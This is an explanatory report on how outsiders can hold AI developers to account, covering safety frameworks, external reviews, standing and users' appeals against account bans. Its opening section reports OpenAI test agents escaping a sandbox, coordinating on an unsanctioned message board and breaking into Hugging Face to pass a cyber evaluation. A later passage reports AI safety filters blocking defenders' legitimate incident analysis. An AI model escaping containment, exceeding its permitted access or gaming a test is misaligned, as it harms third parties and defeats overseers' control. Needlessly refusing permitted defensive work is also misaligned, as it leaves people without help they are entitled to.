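# Who can compel an answer from AI developers: appeal, redress and outside standing under company-written rules, public law and independent bodies

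## What it takes to make a developer answer

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, decide largely for themselves how to test those models and how much risk to accept. Most publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Whether an outsider can demand an explanation, have a decision reviewed or get a mistake corrected depends on who they are and on whether a court, regulator or independent body has power over the company.

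In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Much of the recent argument over who can call a developer to account concerns the break-in.

### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, agents (models set up to act on their own through software tools) escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI dated the compromise to 11–13 July in a technical report published in August. California's attorney general, who later sued OpenAI, said the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

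The best count of the agents comes from outside reviewers. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI brought in to study the models' behaviour, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them later joined the attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, gives the same figures. California's complaint gives only "hundreds". METR thanked OpenAI for its willingness to share broader datasets, so even the independent count depends on data that OpenAI agreed to share.

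OpenAI and California describe the discovery differently. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had found the anomalous activity. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. The chronology in the technical report is consistent with both accounts. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had touched its data. On 19 July an internal alert flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own network, but staff did not connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.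 So OpenAI noticed on its own that its agents were misbehaving, six days after the compromise ended, but it established what they had done to Hugging Face only when the two companies compared findings.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents using an internal server as a message board, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI took it offline, made some changes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The company now concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Hugging Face had no part in the decision to resume, although it suffered much of the harm.

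The number of third parties depends on what one counts. On 28 July OpenAI reported that, apart from Hugging Face, the agents had got into four accounts on four other services during this incident. In a wider review of its agents' activity, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice does not always mean a break-in, because OpenAI also writes to organisations when it cannot tell whether they meant the information to be public. California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions in testing on which it lost control of its agents.

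An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, but the Australian authorities did not hear about it until September. After researchers revealed that agents had also written to several public websites, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for when and how it discloses misalignment incidents (cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions), according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fifteen states have since jointly demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California and LASST have gone to court.

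### Actors and forums

OpenAI has published a good deal about the incident, but that is not the same as being accountable for it. The usual starting point for this distinction is a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to disputes over AI.

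By this definition, OpenAI did well at explaining itself after the incident. It issued a public statement within a day of making the connection, updated it twice in July, spoke at the Black Hat security conference and released a detailed technical report. METR and Redwood Research had some power to question and to judge, because they could examine evidence and publish their own conclusions. But they worked under terms of engagement with OpenAI, and research groups cannot impose penalties. OpenAI also placed its review under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, which may well be a real forum, but Hugging Face has no seat on it.

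Bovens held that the possibility of sanctions separates accountability from voluntarily providing information. The sanctions could be informal, such as bad publicity or the discomfort of having to explain oneself in public. A definition this broad makes nearly every well-known developer accountable to the press, and it becomes hard to say what a regulator adds. Bovens dealt with this by distinguishing vertical accountability, where the forum has formal power over the actor, from horizontal accountability, where the actor gives its account out of moral obligation or free choice. The difference matters most when a developer would rather keep quiet, because a newspaper can embarrass a company that declines to comment, but a court can order it to produce the documents.

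### What a breached firm might want

Transparency, consultation, appeal and other such terms mean quite different things for a firm in Hugging Face's position, though people often use them almost interchangeably.

Transparency gives an affected firm information. Hugging Face, like everyone else, could read OpenAI's day-by-day account of the intrusion, but that did not oblige OpenAI to answer questions. Consultation means that a developer asks for views before it makes a decision. OpenAI has said it is working on a framework for disclosing incidents. Sending Hugging Face a draft for comment would be consultation, but OpenAI could still disregard the comments.

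Contestation is any challenge to what a developer has decided or done. Hugging Face would be contesting OpenAI's conduct if it objected to the decision to resume testing on 7 July, whether in a private letter, a newspaper or a lawsuit. An appeal is narrower: a request that someone with the power to change a particular decision look at it again. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a decision that called for an appeal. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company switched to a model it could run on its own machines, and said it was passing feedback to the providers. That feedback may improve the filters, but it does not oblige anyone to reconsider the blocked requests.

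Redress means putting a wrong right. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and forced Hugging Face to rebuild part of its systems, so redress might consist of deleting the copies, paying for the repairs, apologising, or obeying an order not to run such tests again without better containment. OpenAI helped with the investigation and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities. That help may have been very valuable, but OpenAI decided what to offer.

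Standing is the recognised right of a person or body to bring a complaint or a case. A firm whose servers the agents entered has a very direct injury, while a member of the public who fears another escape would find it much harder to show one. Yet the party with the best claim may not want to use it. Hugging Face, which has OpenAI as a customer, is not a party to LASST's lawsuit, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Delangue may have been satisfied with the response. But if only the direct victim has standing, and that victim has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the developer, a serious failure can pass without a formal challenge.

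### Four questions and a second yardstick

Whether an arrangement gives outsiders any real hold on a developer comes down to four questions:

- Who may ask the developer for an explanation or a correction?
- Must the developer answer?
- Can anyone order a correction?
- What follows if the developer refuses?

The four questions apply to a company policy as readily as to a statute, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, anyone may write to a company that has no duty to reply. A regulator may have the power to fine a company but no practical way to collect. Pi and colleagues cite the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI, which did not comply with fines under the EU's data protection law and has no establishment or assets in the EU for the authorities to reach. Before 20 July, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published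 an account of it, but it faced an earlier problem than these four questions because it did not know which model had powered the attack, and so did not know whom to ask.

The four questions test for compulsion. They are less good at showing whether a procedure treats people decently, and for that there is an established standard in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Principle 31 covers grievance mechanisms outside the courts, including those that companies run themselves. It has eight criteria:

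| Criterion | What it requires of a complaint mechanism |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it is meant for trust it, and someone answers for its fair conduct |
| Accessible | Those people know about it and get help with obstacles such as language, cost or fear of reprisal |
| Predictable | It has a known procedure, an indicative timetable and clear possible outcomes |
| Equitable | Complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms |
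| Transparent | The parties hear how their case is going, and the public can see how the mechanism performs |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies accord with internationally recognised human rights |
| A source of continuous learning | Those who run it use past complaints to prevent future harm |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | For mechanisms at company level, the company consults users on the design and resolves complaints through dialogue |

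A bare email address for complaints would do poorly on these criteria. It might count as accessible, at least to people who knew of it, but it would have no timetable or stated outcomes, and complainants would have little means of seeing the evidence. Equity is probably the hardest criterion for AI developers to meet, because the company that ran an agent normally holds the logs that show what the agent did.

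Under the official commentary on Principle 31, a business cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. Its own mechanism should aim for an agreed solution, and an independent third party should handle any case that needs a ruling. None of the eight criteria requires that the mechanism be able to force the company to comply, so a complaints body could meet all of them and still depend on the company's goodwill to carry out the outcome. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and a company does not break the law merely by disregarding them.

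### How challenged organisations respond

Many people press demands without using any formal mechanism, and some of them win. Pi and colleagues studied 43 such disputes. They drew candidates from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported incidents), two earlier academic studies and the press, and had 87 after removing duplicates. A dispute qualified only if identifiable people had taken concrete action and made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, which ruled out manifestos and general online criticism. One researcher coded every case from news reports, official statements, regulatory findings and legal documents, and two others each independently coded half. The coders disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first had missed some evidence, and settled these after looking for more.

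The challengers fell into four groups: affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers and professional bodies, and regulators. It may seem odd to find regulators there, but Pi and colleagues argue that an authority can end up in a weak position too, when the law has gaps or the company is out of reach. The organisations under challenge accepted accountability, resisted it or circumvented it, and the researchers sorted their evasions into six tactics:

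- denying responsibility
- denying or playing down the harm
- restricting people's ability to contest
- justifying the algorithm
- avoiding scrutiny through opacity
- making strategic concessions or delaying

The last of these is the easiest to mistake for success. An organisation that changes one feature or promises a review may reduce the pressure on itself without granting what its challengers asked for. Pi and colleagues found that victories were often partial, reversible or limited in scope, and they advise campaigners to treat the implementation of a promised change as a separate stage that needs its own pressure.

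The study's cases are evidence against the idea that only formal power gets results. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had graded their A-levels, the school-leaving exams. Protests by Google employees halted the company's contracts for Project Maven, a US military AI programme. According to the study, a combination of factors helped challengers: harm that they could show and trace to someone; allies and publicity; an available alternative to the contested system; authorities with the means and jurisdiction to enforce; and a well-chosen framing of the problem. A company that finds an unidentified agent in its servers can show harm, as the students could, but unlike them it has no obvious culprit, at least for a while.

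We cannot infer from the study how often outsiders succeed. Pi and colleagues deliberately chose well-documented, high-impact cases, and people who gave up early, or who complained and heard nothing back, are unlikely to appear in such a sample. Many of the disputes also concern organisations that used an algorithm, in fields such as education, insurance and policing, rather than developers of general models. The study also stretches Bovens's concept of a forum by treating the challengers themselves as one. Protesters do question and judge, but an organisation that ignores them often risks nothing worse than bad publicity, and the evasions the researchers list suggest that many organisations will take that risk.

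### Duties that nobody outside can invoke

A person who never learns that AI affected a decision cannot contest it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) therefore begins with whether people are notified. The title uses two Sanskrit terms taken from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, *niti* for formal rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what people actually get from them. The study concerns governments' own use of AI, mainly in the US state of North Carolina, but its method suits any set of rules. It involves collecting every instrument that governs a class of AI systems, recording when each was written and whether it binds anyone, and then asking of each who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the harm.

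The paper usefully distinguishes an agency duty, which an institution oversees through its own chain of command, from a right that the affected person can invoke. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also states that it creates no enforceable right. An official who skips the notice may have to explain that to a superior, but the person who should have received it can't use the framework to challenge the omission.

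Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four after. They also coded 49 governance documents from 19 states with help from an AI model, and people reviewed the coding. They found a pattern in North Carolina that they call visibility-first governance, in which rules that let the state see its own AI systems are already in effect, but AI-specific ways to challenge a decision and have it corrected remain advisory. Such protections can also be removed. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal; its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. The inventories of government AI systems continued throughout.

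Inventories and public plans may earn trust before anyone has a binding way to complain, a danger called "legitimacy before protection." This is a prediction, and nine interviews in one state cannot establish it. A close reading of documents shows what people are entitled to, but not how agencies treat them. North Carolina has also assigned owners and dates to the missing protections, with some dates in 2027, so the gap there may still close.

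Developers' safety frameworks raise the same problem in a private setting. A company's commitment to test a model before release gives its staff a task and its safety committee something to check. But an outside firm like Hugging Face can hold the company to that commitment only if something else, such as a statute or a contract, gives it the right. Gaikwad and colleagues call this step the enforcement handoff. They advise readers of a new commitment to look for the later instrument that will carry it out, which in some cases does not exist yet.

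## Company safety frameworks and what they offer outsiders

A safety framework typically names some capabilities that would make a model far more dangerous, such as the ability to help develop a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a group of companies each promised to publish a framework, and twelve did.

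Company safety frameworks give little recourse to outsiders who disagree with a company's judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no complaints procedure for the public and no remedy for people harmed by a model the company misjudged. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes extensively from the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none of the quoted clauses creates an appeal or a remedy.

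Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, but it described the older document as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Stelling and colleagues read version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the framework that xAI released in August 2025.

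### Who decides that a model has crossed a line

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

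The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. A critic who thinks Anthropic has misread its own rules would therefore be asking the officer to overrule a decision the officer had approved.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. A Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence in each and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which can also act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Stelling and colleagues gave only one other company, the South Korean internet firm Naver, an equally high mark for this power of correction. But outsiders have no recognised way to ask the board to use it.

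On 7 August 2026, less than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this view the night before, based on its own recent evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI told the public quickly, within a day, but only after it had run the tests and made the decision.

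Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed three internal councils, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so a scientist with doubts about a Gemini model can no longer tell from the framework whom to write to. Meta mentions a leadership team and consults outside experts where it considers them relevant. Stelling and colleagues found xAI's decision procedure so vague that they gave it 10%, the joint lowest mark.

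### Objections from staff and reviewers

Anthropic's employees have a much better route than outsiders. Only they can report a suspected breach of the policy through a process that resembles a proper complaints procedure. They can report anonymously and have a choice of recipients, at least one of whom must be a board member if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take corrective action if the report proves correct, keep a record and protect the reporter from retaliation. When a proven breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board but can decide whether to tell the public. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a revised reporting policy that lets staff make informal inquiries about possible violations.

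OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI promise their staff less than Anthropic does, at least in these documents. xAI comes closest, as its whistleblower protection extends to reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI refers to a whistleblowing policy, but its framework does not promise whistleblowers protection from retaliation. Google DeepMind and Meta are not among the four companies that Stelling and colleagues rated highly for staff reporting.

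Outside reviewers can criticise Anthropic in public but cannot make it change what it does. Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review at other times. Anthropic picks the reviewers with the Trust's approval and excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company. The reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

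The timing weakens the reviewers' influence. Anthropic sends them the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier, so that reviewers finish before the board and the Trust look at the report. Even then, no clause would require the company to adopt a recommendation or explain why it rejected one.

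Elsewhere, companies decide for themselves whether to involve outsiders. OpenAI brings in third parties to evaluate its safeguards if it thinks this is necessary and good testing is available. Google DeepMind treats outside advice on its safeguards as optional, and xAI decides whether to show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

### Changing the text and publishing the results

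Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The public gets no comment period. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the changes, so readers can easily trace the policy through its five versions between February and July 2026. Outsiders still sometimes influence the wording. After version 3.0 appeared, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic rewrote both within six weeks.

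OpenAI last revised its safety framework in April 2025, and the company and its critics described the result differently. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) highlighted the removal of mass manipulation from the framework's list of risks. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure but concluded that the text "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. If a company does not state how much assurance it needs, outsiders cannot show that it went ahead with too little.

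Anthropic's Risk Reports are probably the fullest regular accounts the companies publish about their models. When Anthropic redacts part of a report, it must say so and tries to give a short reason. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but only for major deployments. Google DeepMind aims to inform the relevant government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety, but does not commit to publishing its evaluation results. xAI promised to share evaluation results but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

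### A biologist writes to Anthropic

Suppose a university biologist tests a released Claude model and concludes that it has crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses that threshold when a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so experts worldwide whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

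The biologist would most obviously write to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include handling reports of possible noncompliance. The list of duties does not limit these reports to staff, so the officer might take the letter seriously. But the promises to investigate promptly, record the findings and protect the person reporting are all part of the staff procedure, and the biologist has no right to a reply.

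It is also doubtful that the biologist is alleging a breach. Anthropic has promised to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. If it sincerely believes that the model is below the threshold, it has kept the promise, even if the biologist is right about the model. Anthropic commissions a third party to review its compliance about once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were sound.

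The Long-Term Benefit Trust looks more promising, because Anthropic has committed to an external review of a Risk Report if the Trust requests one. This is the closest thing in the policy to an independent second look. But the biologist can't make the Trust request a review, and any review may stay private. An employee who found the evidence convincing could file an internal report, but would have the same difficulty naming a rule the company had broken.

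The complaint formally goes no further than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and even if Anthropic agreed with the biologist, the policy would not require it to withdraw the model. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. A tougher standard appears only in the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

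METR got much further than the biologist could, because Anthropic invited it in. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 and concerns a different threshold. Anthropic would reach this threshold if AI progress doubled in pace and automated research plausibly accounted for much of the increase. Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version of the report, thought the public one understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic,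 leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. This was not a successful appeal, as Anthropic had already warned investors on 2 November that it might be about to meet the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review before publication, so it presumably knew METR's opinion and may have given it weight, but the policy did not require it to. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. METR has disclosed that the redactions kept it from communicating forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence an outsider would need to check the November decision.

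It is unclear whether the decision makes an external review compulsory. Anthropic must obtain one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that it concludes has crossed this threshold. The prospectus refers to future models, and the day before filing it, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. A critic could argue that the condition now applies, and Anthropic could answer that no existing model meets it. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide which reading is correct.

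### How the frameworks score

METR, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have compared what the frameworks have in common without grading them. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, graded all twelve. They based their 65 weighted criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. Firm commitments, such as "we will", scored higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider".

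| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best mark on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that has copied the best existing commitment on each point, and the study's abstract puts its overall score at 51%. The gap between that company and the median is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because governance has known solutions. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI. The low governance marks are therefore harder to excuse than the rest. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI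 and Meta, scored zero for internal audit, and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer.

These marks need some care, partly because SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came third overall and second in governance. The study also grades documents rather than conduct, so a company with good practices but a thin document does badly. Other raters who look at more evidence put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Still, the document is the right thing to grade for an outsider who wants to hold a company to its word, because good practices that the company never promised are no use in a complaint.

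Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to external accountability. Discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify, and companies that put off specifying their safeguards leave little for anyone to assess in advance. If anything, the criteria used in the study overstate the frameworks' value for external accountability. The governance dimension covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, and a company could do very well on all of these without answering letters from the public.

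Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company has since rewritten. Some of the changes would probably raise its score. All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report without interference, but Anthropic now makes a similar promise for reviewers of its Risk Reports. It has also given the Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. But it has dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. OpenAI still uses the version of its framework that the study scored.

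### The case for discretion

Developers have good reasons for wanting some freedom, because the science changes fast and a precise promise can turn out to specify the wrong thing. Anthropic clarified its definition of the automated research threshold in April 2026 and revised it again in July, and it concedes that the idea has been hard to turn into a workable test. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses under its first policy, including a round of evaluations finished three days late. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the permitted interval from three months to six.

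That was probably sensible, since a rushed test is not very useful. But the company had found its own breach, decided that it posed minimal risk and then relaxed the rule it had broken. Anyone arguing that a model has crossed a threshold faces the same problem, because the company can change the threshold during the argument. The July revision of the automated research threshold took effect a week before the date on which METR later thought Anthropic might have crossed it. There is no sign that Anthropic was trying to avoid the threshold, which it declared met four months later.

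A company has good reason not to publish details of how its model could help make a pathogen. The case is weaker for trade secrets and other confidential business information, which Anthropic also allows itself to redact, because a reviewer may need that information to judge whether progress is speeding up. METR's access to the private report shows that a company can share such material with a critic without making it public. Secrecy may justify giving the biologist a short answer, but the company should still reply.

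Firm promises could also discourage companies from publishing anything, and there is some evidence for this, though not much. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and the risk has grown now that California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. Six companies that promised a framework at Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one when the study appeared, and outsiders could do little beyond pointing this out. A vague framework is better than none, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

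The promise to pause is the hardest test of these arguments. GovAI describes Anthropic's original policy as requiring the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the commitment to follow this rule regardless of what other companies did.

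Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on, those rivals would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The argument is serious, and Anthropic made it openly. The usual grounds for discretion do not explain the change very well, since the promise did not depend on a particular test that had gone out of date and keeping it would not have revealed any secrets. Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the Risk Reports and external reviews give that claim some support. But the company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before the time when outsiders would most have wanted to rely on it.

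Anthropic now commits to delaying development in only two cases. The first is that it has a clear lead in highly capable models but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is that it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched them. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes a little further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders had no say in the February decision and cannot hold the company to its old promise.

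xAI loosened its commitments with much less explanation. The version of February 2025 committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations. By August it only "may" notify, and the commitment to outside testing had gone. A draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI left out of the final text. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. Companies may have honest reasons for such changes, but an outsider who sees a threshold disappear around the time a model passes it can only guess at them.

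Anthropic recommends that third parties, rather than the companies themselves, should eventually decide which developers have to make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. Amodei has since proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a managed pace of development at the frontier. Such a law could give regulators and evaluators real power over a developer, but the five principles do not include a right for the biologist to complain.

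## Appeals by users: account bans, model behaviour and personal data

Unlike the biologist, a person with a ChatGPT or Claude account has a contract with the developer and a published way to appeal. The appeal covers the loss of the account. People who object to what a model said, or refused to say, have far fewer ways to seek redress, and people who never opened an account must rely on whatever rights the law gives them.

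### A suspended account

On 30 March 2026 OpenAI deactivated the account of a software developer in Kazakhstan, who paid for ChatGPT and also used OpenAI's models in software projects. The developer described this in a post on OpenAI's community forum, *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*. The notice did not name the policy at issue. The developer appealed and answered an AI support agent's questions, and within 24 hours OpenAI rejected the appeal and said it would consider no others. This is only the developer's side, and a company has some reason not to tell suspected abusers how it caught them. Still, OpenAI's published procedure would allow everything the developer describes.

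That procedure starts with a link in the notice or, if there isn't one, an online form. The user supplies account details and any relevant context, and OpenAI says it will respond "as promptly as possible". OpenAI writes in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it "may" give reasons for a ban and "may reassess" it on appeal. Its only firm promise is to reverse the ban if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process. For British users, OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing appeals, with longer for complex cases.

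Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that banned users can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. The Safeguards team, which also designs the systems that detect violations and enforces the usage policy, reviews the appeal. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can, but in November 2026 it was warning of longer waits than usual. Banned users can export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they can retrieve. Neither company describes a second level of appeal or commits to a deadline.

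The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that people accept a decision more readily if they can get a "credible second look" at it. His test for procedures like these requires an accessible way to complain, an impartial review on a published timetable, and a remedy that fixes the mistake. A company may run the first review itself if the reviewers are structurally separate and the user can then go to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the evidence and should answer the user's main points. Silence should not count as a refusal.

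The two companies do reasonably well on access, since their forms are easy to find and free to use. They do badly on impartiality and on giving reasons. Restoring an account is a real remedy, but neither company's appeal page offers anything for the work or income a user lost before reinstatement.

Abiri's test measures whether people have grounds to regard a decision as rightful, not whether the decision was correct. Abiri cites survey research in China which found that the outward forms of law, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made people more accepting even of online censorship. A polished appeals page could have the same effect on banned users without restoring any accounts. Abiri recognises this danger and wants companies to publish a register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes.

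Anthropic reports that it banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans. No AI Lockout, a campaign on behalf of banned users, quotes the company's figures for the following six months as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period. Maynard's *DSA appeals* reports that users of very large online platforms and search engines in the EU won at least a partial reversal in 39.1% of the internal complaints decided in the second half of 2025. The comparison is rough, because those complaints include disputes over individual posts, and TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the total. Many of the accounts Anthropic bans may also belong to spammers who appeal with little expectation of success. A 3% success rate could mean that Anthropic seldom bans people by mistake or that it seldom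 reverses the mistakes it makes, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the reasons for its decisions.

Some bans are mistakes. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *Account Deactivated*, a user asked why the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug closed people's accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket.

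### What the contract allows

A user who loses the appeal can still rely on the contract, which is much more useful in some countries than in others. The table compares OpenAI's two sets of consumer terms, the *Europe Terms of Use* and the *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply everywhere else.

| | Outside Europe | EEA, Switzerland and the UK |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI may close an active account | When it determines that the user broke the rules, that the law requires closure or that the use could cause harm | On the same grounds, but "acting reasonably and objectively" |
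| Where a dispute goes | Binding arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; small claims courts stay open | The user's local courts |
| Class actions | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Limit on compensation | The past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | No fixed sum for consumers |

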